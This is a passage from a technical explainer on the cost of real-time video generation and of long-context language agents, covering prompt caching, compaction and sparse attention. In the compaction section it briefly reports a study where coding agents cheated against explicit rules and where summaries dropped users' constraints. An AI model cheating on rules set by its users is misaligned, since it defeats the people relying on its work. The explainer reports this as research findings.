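A later change lets the GPUs add up their partial results while the rest of the multiplication is still running, which cuts denoising time to 147.4 milliseconds. The character doesn't answer any sooner, because the model then waits for the next piece of audio. The median reply comes 2.1 seconds after the user stops speaking. The voice agent, a separate company's product, takes 1.4 seconds of that, and Runway's video pipeline takes 0.5.

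### Which savings multiply

| Change | Measured effect | Does it multiply with the others? |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation, 100 passes to 4 | 25 times less denoising arithmetic | Yes, for denoising time only |
| Frame-by-frame generation | First frame after 1.3 s instead of 219 s, with distillation | Mainly cuts delay, and makes a window possible |
| Reusing outputs between steps | 1.62 times on Wan, up to 4.41 on Open-Sora-Plan | Hardly at all after distillation |
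| 8-bit attention | 1.27 times on Wan | Yes |
| 4-bit integers throughout | 2.14 times | Yes, but replaces 8-bit |
| Cache upkeep and smaller fixes at Runway | 1.51 times | Yes, where the old code repeats the work |
| Eight GPUs instead of four at Runway | 1.25 times as fast, 1.6 times the GPU time | Cuts delay and raises cost |

These factors come from different models and chips, so multiplying down the column would give a number nobody has measured. Each also applies to only part of the running time. Once distillation has shortened the denoising, the decoder takes up a large share of what remains, and of the gains above, only extra hardware speeds it up much. Runway measured a drop in decoding time from 117 to 96 milliseconds with a rewritten decoder.

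### Dollars per hour of video

The newer chips in the table below are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Their rental price is an assumed $5 an hour, against $3 for an H100. The Cosmos speeds come from Park (2026), *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션*, a Korean summary of Nvidia's report. The Cosmos simulators each have 16 billion parameters, and their video plays at 30 frames per second in the two cases shown.

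| System | Output | Hardware | GPU-hours per hour of video | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.1, 14B, whole clip | 720p, 16 fps | 1 H100 | 370 | $1,110 |
| Wan 2.1, 1.3B, whole clip | 720p, 16 fps | 1 H100 | 81 | $243 |
| Runway Characters, at launch | 704 × 1088, 24 fps | 8 H100s | 8 | $24 |
| Runway Characters, now | 704 × 1088, 24 fps | 4 H100s | 4 | $12 |
| Runway Characters, in tests | 704 × 1088, 24 fps | 3 B200s | 3 | $15 |
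| World Labs' RTFM | "interactive framerates" | 1 H100 | 1 | $3 |
| Cosmos, robot arms | 640 × 352 | 1 GB300 | 0.6 | $3 |
| Cosmos, traffic, seven cameras and LiDAR | 16.7 fps | 16 GB200s | 29 | $144 |

Whether newer chips save money depends on rental prices. Runway can do the work of four H100s with three B200s, so switching saves money only if renting a B200 costs less than 4/3 as much as renting an H100.

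The compute that the Cosmos models need rises quickly with what the simulator has to show. With one camera, the traffic model keeps up with real time on a single GB200. Self-driving cars have several cameras, though, and with seven of them plus a simulated laser scanner, 16 of the chips produce only a little over half the frames needed for real time. The robot-arm model runs faster than real time, which is an advantage when the frames go to a robot's control program, because the program doesn't need them at normal speed. A third Cosmos model, which turns the output of a physics simulator into realistic footage, makes 15.85 frames per second on one GB200.

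A model's parameter count is a poor guide to how much compute it needs to generate video. Agarwal and colleagues also ran Live Avatar, an open talking-head model with 14 billion parameters, at Runway's resolution. Live Avatar is a quarter of the size of Runway's model but needed 166 trillion operations per frame, compared with 93 trillion. It generated 6.3 frames per second on the same four GPUs. Runway chose the competing models and ran the tests itself, and it didn't compare the videos' visual quality.

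World Labs' *RTFM* (2025) describes a model that lets a user move through a scene and runs on a single H100. It doesn't give the model's resolution, frame rate or size, so we don't know how much video the $3 buys. World Labs estimates that streaming 4K video at 60 frames per second would require producing over 100,000 tokens per second, and that remembering an hour of it would require attending to more than 100 million. It considers neither practical on current hardware.

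The cost of Runway's second real-time system can't be estimated even that roughly, because the company gives neither the number of GPUs nor the size of the model. Runway's *Introducing GWM Worlds 2* (2026) describes a model that generates 720p video with sound at 24 frames per second while the user steers the scene. Runway converted it from a model that generates whole clips at once, and it attends to a sliding window of past frames. Runway acknowledges that real-time generation still gives up fidelity for speed, and that fast camera turns can degrade textures and shapes.

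Buying finished clips costs far more than renting GPUs for a live stream. Google charges $0.07 per second for 720p video from Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, after a 30 percent price cut in November 2026, according to gen-ai.news' *Real-Time Video at Batch Size One* (2026). An hour at that price is $252, about 21 times the hourly cost of Runway's four H100s. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Google's price also has to cover profit, unused capacity and research, and its model is more general. A price is also a poor guide to computation when the seller doesn't disclose the model's size and number of steps.

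### What the company figures leave out

The $12 an hour for Runway assumes that the GPUs are always busy, which isn't possible. A worker (the program and its four GPUs) takes a median of 6.5 minutes to start, mostly to compile and warm up. That is much longer than a typical conversation, so Runway has to keep enough workers running for peak demand and pay for them even when they're idle. It hasn't published how busy they are, but if they stream a third of the time, the real cost is $36 an hour. Starting a session also adds five to ten seconds before the first frames appear, which matters for a short chat.

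In the live sessions that Agarwal and colleagues measured, the character spent 52 to 61 percent of the time listening, and the model has to generate a listening face at the same rate as a speaking one. The GPUs cost $25 to $31 per hour of speech.

Language model providers lower their costs by running many users' requests through a GPU together, because a single request leaves much of the chip idle. Runway can't do this because one user's 757 tokens already keep the main matrix multiplications at about two thirds of the H100's peak, and a second user would nearly double the time for each step. The number of GPUs therefore rises in proportion to the number of people talking, and adding users doesn't make the service much cheaper per person.

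Speed figures seldom come with a measurement of how much quality was lost. Agarwal and colleagues' lip-sync tests compare their optimised software with their earlier software, both running the same four-step model, but don't compare that model with a slower one that takes many steps. NVIDIA did compare four-step and many-step versions of its traffic simulator. According to Park, the four-step version scored worse on image realism, video quality and laser-scanner accuracy than the slower original, which takes 35 steps with guidance. It also fell behind NVIDIA's previous generation on video quality and agreement between cameras. Because the four-step version generates video frame by frame as well as taking fewer steps, the results don't show how much each change contributed to the loss. NVIDIA adds that separate validation is needed to establish whether its simulators are good enough to train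 and test robots.

### The closure of Sora

OpenAI released Sora 2 at the end of September 2025, along with a free app for making and sharing short clips. In March 2026 it announced it was closing the app. The Wall Street Journal reported that Sora had been costing about $1 million a day. Forbes had put the cost at about $15 million a day in November 2025.

The Forbes estimate multiplies a cost per clip by a guess at the number of clips. Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, estimated that a ten-second clip cost OpenAI about $1.30. The app had about 4.5 million downloads, and Forbes assumed that a quarter of the people who downloaded it made ten clips a day. That gives 11.3 million clips a day, at a cost of nearly $15 million.

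The $1.30 estimate is plausible for a large model without much optimisation. At $3 an hour, it would pay for 26 minutes on an H100, and the larger Wan model needs 31 minutes to generate half as much video. But $1.30 works out to $0.13 per second of video, and OpenAI was charging outside developers $0.10 per second for the standard model, so either OpenAI sold video at a loss or the estimate was too high.

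The number of clips is the weaker part of the estimate, because many people who download an app soon stop using it. The Journal reported that Sora's users peaked at about a million and then fell below 500,000. If a quarter of 500,000 people made ten clips a day at $1.30 each, the bill would be $1.6 million, which is close to the reported $1 million. The two estimates can therefore differ by a factor of 15 even with the same cost per clip.

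Bill Peebles, who led Sora, called its economics "completely unsustainable" in October 2025. Yet its reported running costs of $1 million a day amount to $365 million a year, less than 3 percent of the roughly $13 billion that OpenAI took in during 2025. Closing Sora also ended a deal in which Disney was to invest $1 billion, enough to cover those costs for more than two and a half years. OpenAI was short of computing power and wanted its GPUs for coding and business products, which had paying customers. Sora's audience was also shrinking, and cheaper generation would have reduced the losses but not brought the users back.

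## What does a long context cost a language agent?

Most of a video model's cost comes from generating tokens. A language agent generates comparatively few, and most of its cost comes from processing input. The program around the model resends the whole transcript at every step, as in the Codex example, so the user pays for the earliest messages hundreds of times. The total cost therefore grows with the square of the number of steps, even if each step adds only a little text.

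### The re-reading formula

Suppose each step adds c tokens to the transcript, counting both the model's output and whatever the tool returns. The first call reads c tokens, the second 2c, and the n-th nc. Over n steps, the model reads

c + 2c + … + nc = c · n(n + 1)/2

An agent that takes 200 steps of 5,000 tokens ends with a transcript of 1 million tokens, but its model reads 100.5 million tokens along the way because it rereads the transcript at every step. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once reads only 1 million. The agent would read less if it took fewer, larger steps, and doing the same work in 100 steps of 10,000 tokens would cut its reading by about half.

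Real steps are usually smaller than 5,000 tokens. *TripleKV* (2026), a paper on a system for managing agents' KV caches, gives 1,000 to 2,500 new tokens per turn as typical. *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on coding agents that took 157 rounds on average and added an average of 429 tokens in each. Their average context was 32,700 tokens, and the formula predicts 33,900. The match is partly luck, because these are averages over tasks of very different lengths. A typical task in this record involved reading about 5 million tokens, although the transcript was under 70,000 tokens long.

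### What prompt caching saves

Without a cache, the provider would have to run all 100.5 million tokens through the network. The number of attention comparisons would grow even faster than the number of tokens, because in every call each token attends to all the tokens before it. Step k would need (ck)²/2 comparisons per layer, and the total over n steps is about c²n³/6, so it grows with the cube of the number of steps.

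With a KV cache, each token goes through the network once and attends once to every token before it, for a total of (cn)²/2 comparisons. That is about n/3 times fewer than without the cache, or 67 times fewer in the 200-step example. The rest of the arithmetic is proportional to the number of tokens processed, and it falls 100-fold in the same example.

Providers pass on part of this saving as a discount on cached tokens. If a cached token costs a tenth of the normal price, the user pays full price for 1 million new tokens and a tenth for 99.5 million cached ones, which comes to the same bill as 10.95 million tokens at full price. The input bill is

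p · cn + q · cn(n − 1)/2

where p is the price of a new token and q the price of a cached one. Caching makes the coefficient of the quadratic term smaller, but the term is still there. It overtakes the linear term at n = 1 + 2p/q, which is step 21 if q is a tenth of p. The size of the steps makes no difference to that number.

*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared long agent tasks with and without prompt caching on four models from three providers and found savings of 41 to 80 percent.

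The discount disappears if the agent waits too long between calls. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, storing new tokens costs 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal price for an hour. An agent on Claude Opus 5.5 with an 800,000-token transcript can read it from the cache on the next call for 16 cents. If the agent first runs a six-minute test suite, a five-minute cache will have expired, and storing the transcript again costs $4.

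### Why memory is the bottleneck

Caching removes repeated arithmetic, but the provider has to store the keys and values and load them for every call. *HBF Sucks?* (2026), a study of flash memory for serving language models, argues that serving agents therefore depends less on computation than on the capacity and speed of memory. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 has 32 layers, with keys and values of 1,024 numbers each, so by the same calculation as for Wan, its cache takes 131,072 bytes per token. Even for this small model, a million-token transcript would need 131 GB, more than an H100's 80 GB.

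The GPU also has to read the entire cache for every token it writes. *VeriCache* (2026) puts the time per token for a long-context version of this model on an H100 at about 5 milliseconds with 5,000 tokens of context and 25 milliseconds with 500,000. The GPU spends nearly all of this time reading memory. At the H100's rated speed, the arithmetic for one token with 500,000 tokens of context would take about 0.3 milliseconds.

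An agent's language model writes one token at a time and reads its cache for each one, whereas a video model generates thousands of tokens per reading. Serving several users together helps less when contexts are long, because users can share the model's weights but each needs a separate cache. *Lachesis* (2026) found that the largest context in an agent workload was 29 times as large as the largest in a chatbot workload. Systems in which a lead agent delegates to others also hold several contexts at once.

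Between steps, providers often move the cache to cheaper storage, and the network connection to that storage can then limit how fast the system runs. Wu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University found that their GPUs were partly idle during agent tasks while they waited for caches to load. DeepSeek-V3.2 needed about 22 GB of cached data for every 10¹⁵ operations. At half their rated speed, eight H100s would need about 87 GB per second, but the storage link of a typical eight-GPU server carries at most 50 GB per second. Wu and colleagues loaded some of the caches through the machines that write the output, whose storage links were mostly unused. This nearly doubled the number of requests the system could serve.

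Sparse attention, in which the model attends to only part of the past, makes this imbalance worse if the cache stays the same size. DeepSeek-V3.2, which uses sparse attention, does less arithmetic than the earlier V3 and so needs several times as much cached data per operation. Models that replace part of the cache with a fixed-size memory reduce the data as well as the arithmetic.

### Late-2026 prices

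The prices below, in dollars per million tokens, come from Anthropic's price list, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The Google prices took effect on 1 December. The last two columns give the input cost of 200 steps of 5,000 tokens, first with the shortest cache each provider offers and then with no cache.

| Model | Input | Storing in cache | Cached input | Output | Example, cached | Example, uncached |
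|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $10 | $0.20 | $40 | $29.90 | $804 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $5 | $0.20 | $20 | $24.90 | $402 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $10 | $0.40 | $40 | $49.80 | $804 |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | $4 | no extra charge | $0.20 | $20 | $23.90 | $402 |

Cached tokens now cost a twentieth of the input price in three of these rows and a fortieth for Fable 5.2. Fable's new input costs twice as much as Opus's, but the example costs only a fifth more because Anthropic charges 20 cents per million cached tokens for both. Re-reading remains the largest item even when output is included. If the model writes 1,000 of the 5,000 tokens in each step, output on Fable adds $8 to the $10 for new input and $19.90 for re-reading.

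None of the four rows includes a surcharge for long prompts, but this is a recent change. In September, OpenAI charged double for input and cache, and 1.5 times as much for output, on any *GPT-6 Astra* request above 272,000 tokens. Cached input also cost more, at $1 per million tokens. The example would have cost about $213 on that model, over four times as much as on its successor. Some cheaper and older models still have surcharges. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much once the prompt, including cached tokens, passes 100,000 tokens, and Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro above 200,000.

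### Where agents' tokens go

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models on 500 real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, four times each. The agents used about 3,500 times as many tokens per problem as a model answering a single coding question, and about 1,200 times as many as a conversation about code. Input grows quadratically because the transcript is sent back at each step, though Bai and colleagues call the growth "exponential".

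The most detailed cost analysis covers Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cached input was the largest expense in every phase of the work, from setup to final checks, even though an output token costs 50 times as much as a cached one at list prices. In one run of about 30 rounds, the cost of re-reading cached input rose smoothly, while the expensive rounds were those in which the agent opened a file, ran tests or wrote a long script.

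Total token use depended heavily on the model's behavior. Kimi-K2 and Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5. For several of the more expensive models, about half of all file actions were repeats on the same files. When the same model tried the same problem four times, the most expensive run used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off.

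Agents that work by talking to one another divide their tokens differently from agents that work alone. *Tokenomics* (2026) measured a multi-agent coding system in which input made up 53.9 percent of tokens, output 24.4 percent and reasoning 21.6 percent. In that system, reviewing code used more tokens than writing it.

### Do longer tasks cost more per hour?

If a task that takes a person twice as long takes an agent twice as many steps, re-reading should cost four times as much, and the cost per hour of human work should double. But Bai and colleagues found only a modest rank correlation (0.32) between token use and experts' estimates of how long each problem would take a developer. About 7 percent of the problems rated under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem rated over an hour. When the models were asked to predict their own token use, their predictions were usually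 too low, and the correlation with actual use was at most 0.39.

These tasks are short, so they may not show what happens over many hours. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Toby Ord estimates that GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks. The cost per task therefore rises from roughly $10 to $240, a 25-fold increase for tasks 2.7 times as long. Re-reading the context would explain about a sevenfold increase, so something else, perhaps failed attempts, must account for the rest. The trend is disputed, because among tasks that models complete successfully, longer ones don't seem to cost more relative to what a person would be paid to do them.

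### Compaction

When a transcript grows too long, most agent programs, like Codex, replace it with a shorter one, usually a summary that the model writes. This is called compaction.

Suppose the agent in the 200-step example compacts its transcript into a 10,000-token summary every 40 steps, when the transcript reaches about 200,000 tokens. It would then read about 23 million tokens, including those it reads to write the summaries, instead of 100.5 million. The agent reads about the same number of tokens in each stretch of 40 steps, so the total grows linearly with the length of the task.

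Compaction saves less money than this suggests, because cached tokens are already cheap. On Fable 5.2, it cuts the example's bill from about $30 to $16, including the cost of writing the summaries. Compaction also takes time. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that each summary requires a full model call over much of the context, and *Slipstream* (2026) describes how the agent normally pauses until the summary is done.

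Another reason to compact early is that long contexts can reduce accuracy, a problem that would remain even if cached tokens were free. *Slipstream* cites studies in which accuracy fell by 14 to 85 percent as the context grew, even when all the relevant information was still there.

Deleting only old tool results can cost more than it saves, because it changes the middle of the prompt and the cache can't be used for anything after the change. Suppose an agent on Opus 5.5 deletes 20,000 tokens that sit just before the last 40,000. Storing those 40,000 in the cache again costs about 19 cents more than reading them from it, and the shorter prompt saves 0.4 cents per step, so the deletion saves money only after nearly 50 steps.

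### What summaries lose

*KVMem* (2026) argues that a summary isn't guaranteed to keep everything an agent will need. Since a summary is shorter than the transcript, two different transcripts can have the same summary. If a later question has a different answer for each transcript, an agent with only the summary can't answer correctly in both cases. The model writing the summary would have to know the question in advance to be sure of keeping the right details.

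*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested an extreme case by compressing 2,000 pharmacology facts about 37-fold and asking a model about 20 of them. The model answered 8 correctly and reported the other 12 as missing. Getting 8 right is surprising because the summary had room for only about 3 percent of the facts at full length. The model may have known some of the answers already.

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test on realistic tasks in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*. They had agents reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild software and train small language models, and forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. The threshold made no measurable difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run at 160,000 tokens. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored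 0.38 on reproducing papers at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 at 260,000 and above.

Using a smaller model to write the summaries saved money but sometimes lowered quality. With summaries by Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4's score on the papers fell from 0.59 to 0.43, while Opus 4.6's barely changed. Saving the full transcript to a file, so the agent could look things up later, didn't improve on ordinary summaries.

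However, the agents did lose instructions. They had to rebuild software under three rules against cheating, which banned copying the original program, banned internet access, and required an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, the tenth about two, and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the summary prompt included an instruction to keep constraints. Once a summary left out a rule, nothing put it back in the next one. Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

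Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The summaries dropped 19 percent of the instructions, or 24.5 percent according to a second AI judge. They dropped 6 percent of the instructions on which features to build, about 36 percent of those on how to work, and 37 percent of those on what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a missing feature request by looking at its files, but a request not to touch a folder may exist only in the conversation. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues found that only 17 percent of such constraints survived, but it mostly tested open models with smaller windows and artificially cut off the transcripts at 100,000 tokens.

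None of this shows that compaction makes agents break rules. In Salle and colleagues' runs, cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent that is already cheating may be less likely to mention the rule in its summary. Salle and colleagues also didn't measure whether the real users got worse results.

A user who knows the rules in advance can put them in the system prompt (the standing instructions). In the software task, the rules were in the user's first message, which the summary replaced, but the program copied its system prompt into every new context. A 500-token rule in the system prompt would stay in place through every compaction, and re-reading it 200 times on Opus 5.5 would cost about 2 cents.

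## Can a model attend to less of the past without losing what it needs?

The designs in this section have each token attend to only part of the past, whereas compaction shortens an agent's history before the model reads it. These designs leave the attention operation unchanged, with its queries, keys and softmax weights, so developers can often convert an existing model instead of training a new one. Whether this works depends on how the model picks the tokens to attend to. It can follow a fixed rule, keep only recent frames, use where the camera was pointing, or search by content.

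### Radial Attention

In a video model, a token draws most of its information from nearby tokens. In *Radial Attention*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) averaged the attention weights in HunyuanVideo, an open 13-billion-parameter model that generates whole clips. They found that the weights fall roughly exponentially with distance, both across frames and within a frame, and based a fixed rule for which tokens to compare on this finding.

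Suppose a latent frame has s tokens, numbered in order. Each token attends to every token in its own frame and in the frames directly before and after it. In frames two or three steps away, it attends only to tokens whose number is within s/2 of its own. In frames four to seven steps away, the limit is s/4, and the limit halves again each time the distance doubles. Every token also attends to the whole first frame.

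Each doubling of the distance brings in twice as many frames, but the model reads half as much of each one. A doubling therefore adds at most 4s comparisons per token, however far away the frames are. A clip of f latent frames has about log₂ f doublings, so for n tokens the total is at most

4s · n · log₂ f

Since f = n/s, this grows as n log n, while full attention needs n² comparisons.

The test with the most tokens was a 509-frame HunyuanVideo clip at 720p, or 128 latent frames and about 461,000 tokens. Each token attended to about 54,000 tokens on average, the equivalent of 15 frames, and attention took about nine times less arithmetic. But generating the clip on eight H100s was only 3.7 times faster, taking 781 seconds instead of 2,895.

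The speedup is smaller because the factor of nine applies only to the comparisons between tokens. The model still has to compute queries, keys and values and run the feed-forward network for every token, and the GPUs still have to exchange data. If attention ran nine times faster, the two timings imply that it originally took about 2,400 seconds and everything else about 500. The other work would now take about two thirds of the total time, and even if attention took no time, generating the clip would be less than six times faster than it was originally.

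Arithmetic accounts for only part of those 500 seconds. In the larger Wan, which is about the same size as HunyuanVideo, the linear terms would make up about 6 percent of the arithmetic at this length, or roughly 170 seconds. Communication between the GPUs and a less efficient attention routine probably account for the rest, though Li and colleagues don't break the time down.

The speedup grows with the length of the clip. Going from 253 frames to 509 multiplied the generation time by 3.6 with full attention and by 2.3 with Radial Attention. At HunyuanVideo's normal length of about five seconds, the speedup was only 1.9 times, partly because the first 12 denoising steps still used full attention to protect quality. Li and colleagues also applied the method to a model distilled to eight steps and made it another 1.6 times faster.

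HunyuanVideo needs extra training to make 509-frame clips, whichever kind of attention it uses. Without it, the model's score on Vision Reward, an automatic stand-in for human ratings, fell from 0.119 at the normal length to 0.054 at 509 frames. After training on 2,000 long videos, it scored 0.133 with full attention and 0.134 with Radial Attention. On eight H100s, the training took 94 hours with full attention and 21 hours with Radial Attention.

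None of these scores measures whether a place looks the same when the camera returns to it, which is where a fixed rule is most likely to fail. In a frame 64 steps away, about ten seconds of video, a token can attend to only the 3 percent of the picture closest to its own position. If a red door was on the left of the screen then and is on the right now, its current tokens can't attend to its earlier ones. They can get that information only through the first frame or the frames in between. The cost still grows with the square of the resolution, because s appears in the formula both on its own and inside n.

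### Recent frames and a few anchors

Attending only to a window of recent frames is simpler, and in the earlier estimate it made generating a one-minute video about ten times faster. But a model often breaks down if the window slides forward and drops everything behind it.

The cause is the softmax, which makes the attention weights add up to one even when no token is relevant. Trained transformers tend to put the spare weight on the first tokens in the sequence, which every later token can attend to. Suppose one of those first tokens gets a score of 4 and three recent tokens each get 0. The first token receives 95 percent of the weight, and the recent ones less than 2 percent each. Once the window moves past the first token, each recent token gets 33 percent, and the model mixes in a lot of information it had learned to ignore.

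The remedy is to keep a few early tokens in the cache permanently, as anchors. In video, the anchor frames also preserve how a scene or character looked at the start. *DecMem* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory for world models, lists LongLive, a 2025 system for long interactive videos, among the systems that add anchors to a sliding window. Runway Characters also combines anchors with a sliding window.

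Language models can also use windows with anchors, without retraining. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (Gervais, 2026) compared these windowed models with models converted to linear attention, which sums the past into a fixed-size memory. The windowed models scored 2 to 10 times higher on tests of long-context reasoning. But they can't retrieve a fact from outside the window, so the result may reflect how much the converted models lose more than how much a window keeps.

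The model loses everything between the anchors and the window, so with a five-second window it has to make up a street again when the user returns to it after 30 seconds.

### Compressing old frames

A model can keep old frames in less and less detail instead of dropping them. Li and colleagues describe FramePack as generating short clips one after another and encoding the earlier frames into a fixed number of tokens.

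A growing history can fit into a fixed number of tokens if each frame gets half as many tokens as the one after it. If the latest frame has 3,600 tokens, the whole history never takes more than 3,600 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …) = 7,200 tokens. The computation per frame stays constant, as with a window, so the total grows linearly with the length of the video.

But a frame ten steps back gets only three or four tokens, enough to record little more than its overall colour. Shrinking the frames more slowly helps for a while. If each frame keeps 90 percent as many tokens as the one after it, the history takes up to 36,000 tokens and the tenth frame back still has about 1,250. After a minute of video, though, the oldest frames again have almost no tokens. Any fixed token budget has this problem because it is split among more and more frames. Compression therefore works when only a film's general look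 has to carry over, but fails when a character returns to a sign and its lettering has to match.

### Looking up frames by camera position

When a user explores a generated world, the model usually has the camera's position and can use it to find relevant past frames. WorldMem and Context as Memory, two systems from 2025, store past frames with the camera's position and direction. Before generating a new view, they find the stored frames that show the same area and add them to the context. The model attends to a limited number of frames, so attention takes about the same amount of compute for each new frame, even as the stored collection grows.

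Yang and colleagues tested WorldMem against two Minecraft models that use only a window. They gave each model 221 real frames, about 22 seconds of play, and had it generate the next 120. The table shows how closely the generated frames matched the real ones, measured as peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) in decibels. Higher is better, and a gain of 10 decibels means the squared error is a tenth as large. The last row is DecMem, Yang and colleagues' own design.

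| Model | What it remembers | PSNR, frames 1–8 | PSNR, frames 113–120 | Frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MineWorld | Last 32 frames | 20.3 | 14.6 | 0.16 |
| Oasis | Last 8 frames | 24.1 | 13.4 | 1.98 |
| WorldMem | Last 8 frames, plus frames found by camera position | 26.5 | 19.1 | 0.54 |
| DecMem | Last 8 latent frames, plus blocks found by content | 30.1 | 25.2 | 3.65 |

By the end of the test, WorldMem's squared error was about a quarter of Oasis's, so looking up old frames probably helped. The lookups also made WorldMem slower than Oasis. The two models differ in architecture and training too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of memory.

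Looking up frames by camera position works only when the model knows the position, which rules out text and most ordinary film. The rule for choosing frames is also written by hand, so training can't improve it. Yang and colleagues mainly criticize WorldMem for retrieving whole frames when often only part of a frame is useful. The rule can also pick the wrong frame. Two cameras can point at the same spot while a wall blocks one camera's view, and an old frame can show a tree that has since been cut down.

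### Why attending to everything also makes the video worse

Yang and colleagues let every token attend to the whole history and relied on training to determine which parts mattered. The time to generate each chunk rose linearly with the length of the history, so total generation time rose quadratically with the video's length. Image quality also collapsed in long videos, and more computing power wouldn't fix that.

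They traced the second problem to the softmax. As the history grows, thousands of barely relevant tokens each take a tiny share of the attention weight, leaving less for the few that matter. Suppose one old token contains what the model needs and scores 8, while every other token scores 0. The useful token gets 75 percent of the weight when there are 1,000 others, 23 percent when there are 10,000, and 3 percent when there are 100,000.

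Yang and colleagues saw this pattern when they measured attention weights during generation. The share of attention going to negligible tokens (weights below 0.02) rose steadily, and the share going to important ones (above 0.05) fell. Reducing the weight of all distant tokens improved the video after about frame 700 but made it worse between frames 300 and 700, because it suppressed useful memories along with useless ones.

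DecMem uses two kinds of attention. One covers only the last eight latent frames, and the other searches the whole history. The second kind divides each past frame into six blocks and averages each block into a summary. It then compares the summary of the block it is generating with all the past summaries, picks the 80 best matches, and attends to every token in those blocks. A learned gate controls how much of this output to add to the output from the recent frames.

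The search still checks every old summary, but there are only six per frame, so the time per chunk stays nearly constant. Yang and colleagues also removed each part in turn. Without the search, the model produced the worst video at every length. Without the window of recent frames, it did well at first but was worse than full attention after about 600 frames. Retrieving more blocks didn't always help. Around frame 800, retrieving 100 blocks instead of 80 made two of the three quality scores slightly worse.

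DecMem's quality still declines, with a PSNR of 20.6 around frame 800. It is also too slow for live play at 3.65 frames per second, though it runs 20 denoising steps and Yang and colleagues haven't distilled it to use fewer. It is most likely to lose small objects. Each block covers a sixth of the picture, so a torch on a distant wall barely changes the block's average, and the search may never retrieve the block that contains it.

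### Choosing by content in language models

Sparse attention in language models has to find tokens by their content, because text has no camera position to search by and an agent may suddenly need a file name it saw 300,000 tokens ago.

DeepSeek's version uses a small extra network, which the company calls the Lightning Indexer. For each new token, the indexer gives every earlier token a quick relevance score, and ordinary attention then covers only the k tokens with the highest scores. For a text of L tokens, the cost is roughly

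a · L²/2 + b · k · L

where a is the cost of one quick score and b the cost of one full comparison. Because a is much smaller than b, the method saves a lot of arithmetic, but the first term is still quadratic.

In *SubQ-1.1-Small Technical Report*, Ramirez, Whedon and colleagues estimate that the indexer needs more arithmetic than the attention it serves beyond about 52,000 tokens. If so, the indexer does about 19 times as much arithmetic as that attention at a million tokens. They work for Subquadratic, a competitor of DeepSeek, and they say DeepSeek's later V4 model has the same limit. V4 searches a compressed version of the text and also attends to all distant text in a heavily compressed form. Both changes make the quadratic term smaller without removing it.

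Attention's compute grows with the square of context length, which matters at the lengths agents now reach. According to NVIDIA's *Co-Designing Sparse Attention for Efficient Long-Context Inference* (2026), attention takes more compute than any other part of running a model once contexts reach hundreds of thousands of tokens.

Two methods from October 2026 avoid scoring every token by organising the history hierarchically. *Latent Sparse Attention* (Whittington, 2026) groups similar keys into clusters. It scores each query against the clusters first, then against only the keys in the most promising ones. At 10 million tokens, this made one attention layer of GLM-5.3-Flash, a model that already used sparse attention, 22.7 times faster at processing input and 4.6 times faster at generating output, with similar accuracy.

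Millidge (2026), in *Subquadratic Attention with a Hierarchical Tree-Structured Indexer*, builds a tree of summaries up to six levels deep that each query searches from the top down. Converting an existing model took a billion tokens of training, a small amount by current standards, and the converted models kept their scores on retrieval, mathematics and agentic coding. Total computation still grows faster than the length of the text, but more slowly than its square. The risk in both designs is that a cluster's summary may not resemble the query, in which case the search never reaches the useful token inside it.

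### SubQ

Subquadratic reports that in its SubQ models, the compute for finding the relevant tokens and for attending to them grows linearly with context length. According to its *Introducing SubQ 1.1 Small* (2026), Subquadratic built SubQ 1.1 Small, the second version, by replacing the attention in an existing open-weight model and training it on about a trillion more tokens. The company hasn't disclosed how the model chooses which tokens to attend to.

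According to SubQ's published figures, each token attends to 0.13 percent of a 12-million-token text, or about 16,000 tokens. The reported savings in attention arithmetic at other lengths are about what a fixed budget of 16,000 tokens would give: 2.1 times at 32,000 tokens, 8 times at 128,000 and 64.5 times at a million. SubQ doesn't match the speed of full attention until the text reaches around 16,000 tokens. With a fixed budget, attention arithmetic grows linearly with the length of the text, but SubQ's method for finding the right 16,000 tokens among 12 million without checking them all has not been disclosed.

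On an H100, one attention layer using Subquadratic's SSA kernel processed a million tokens in 0.97 seconds, 56 times faster than the 54.2 seconds taken by FlashAttention-2, a standard fast implementation of full attention. Bruccoleri and Sinanan-Singh (2026), at the evaluation company Appen, measured the same speedup in *Benchmarking Subquadratic’s latest model & SSA Kernel*. The test timed attention alone, leaving out the kind of work that reduced Radial Attention's saving from a factor of 9 to 3.7. If the rest of a model took 3 percent of the original time, the whole model would be 21 times faster.

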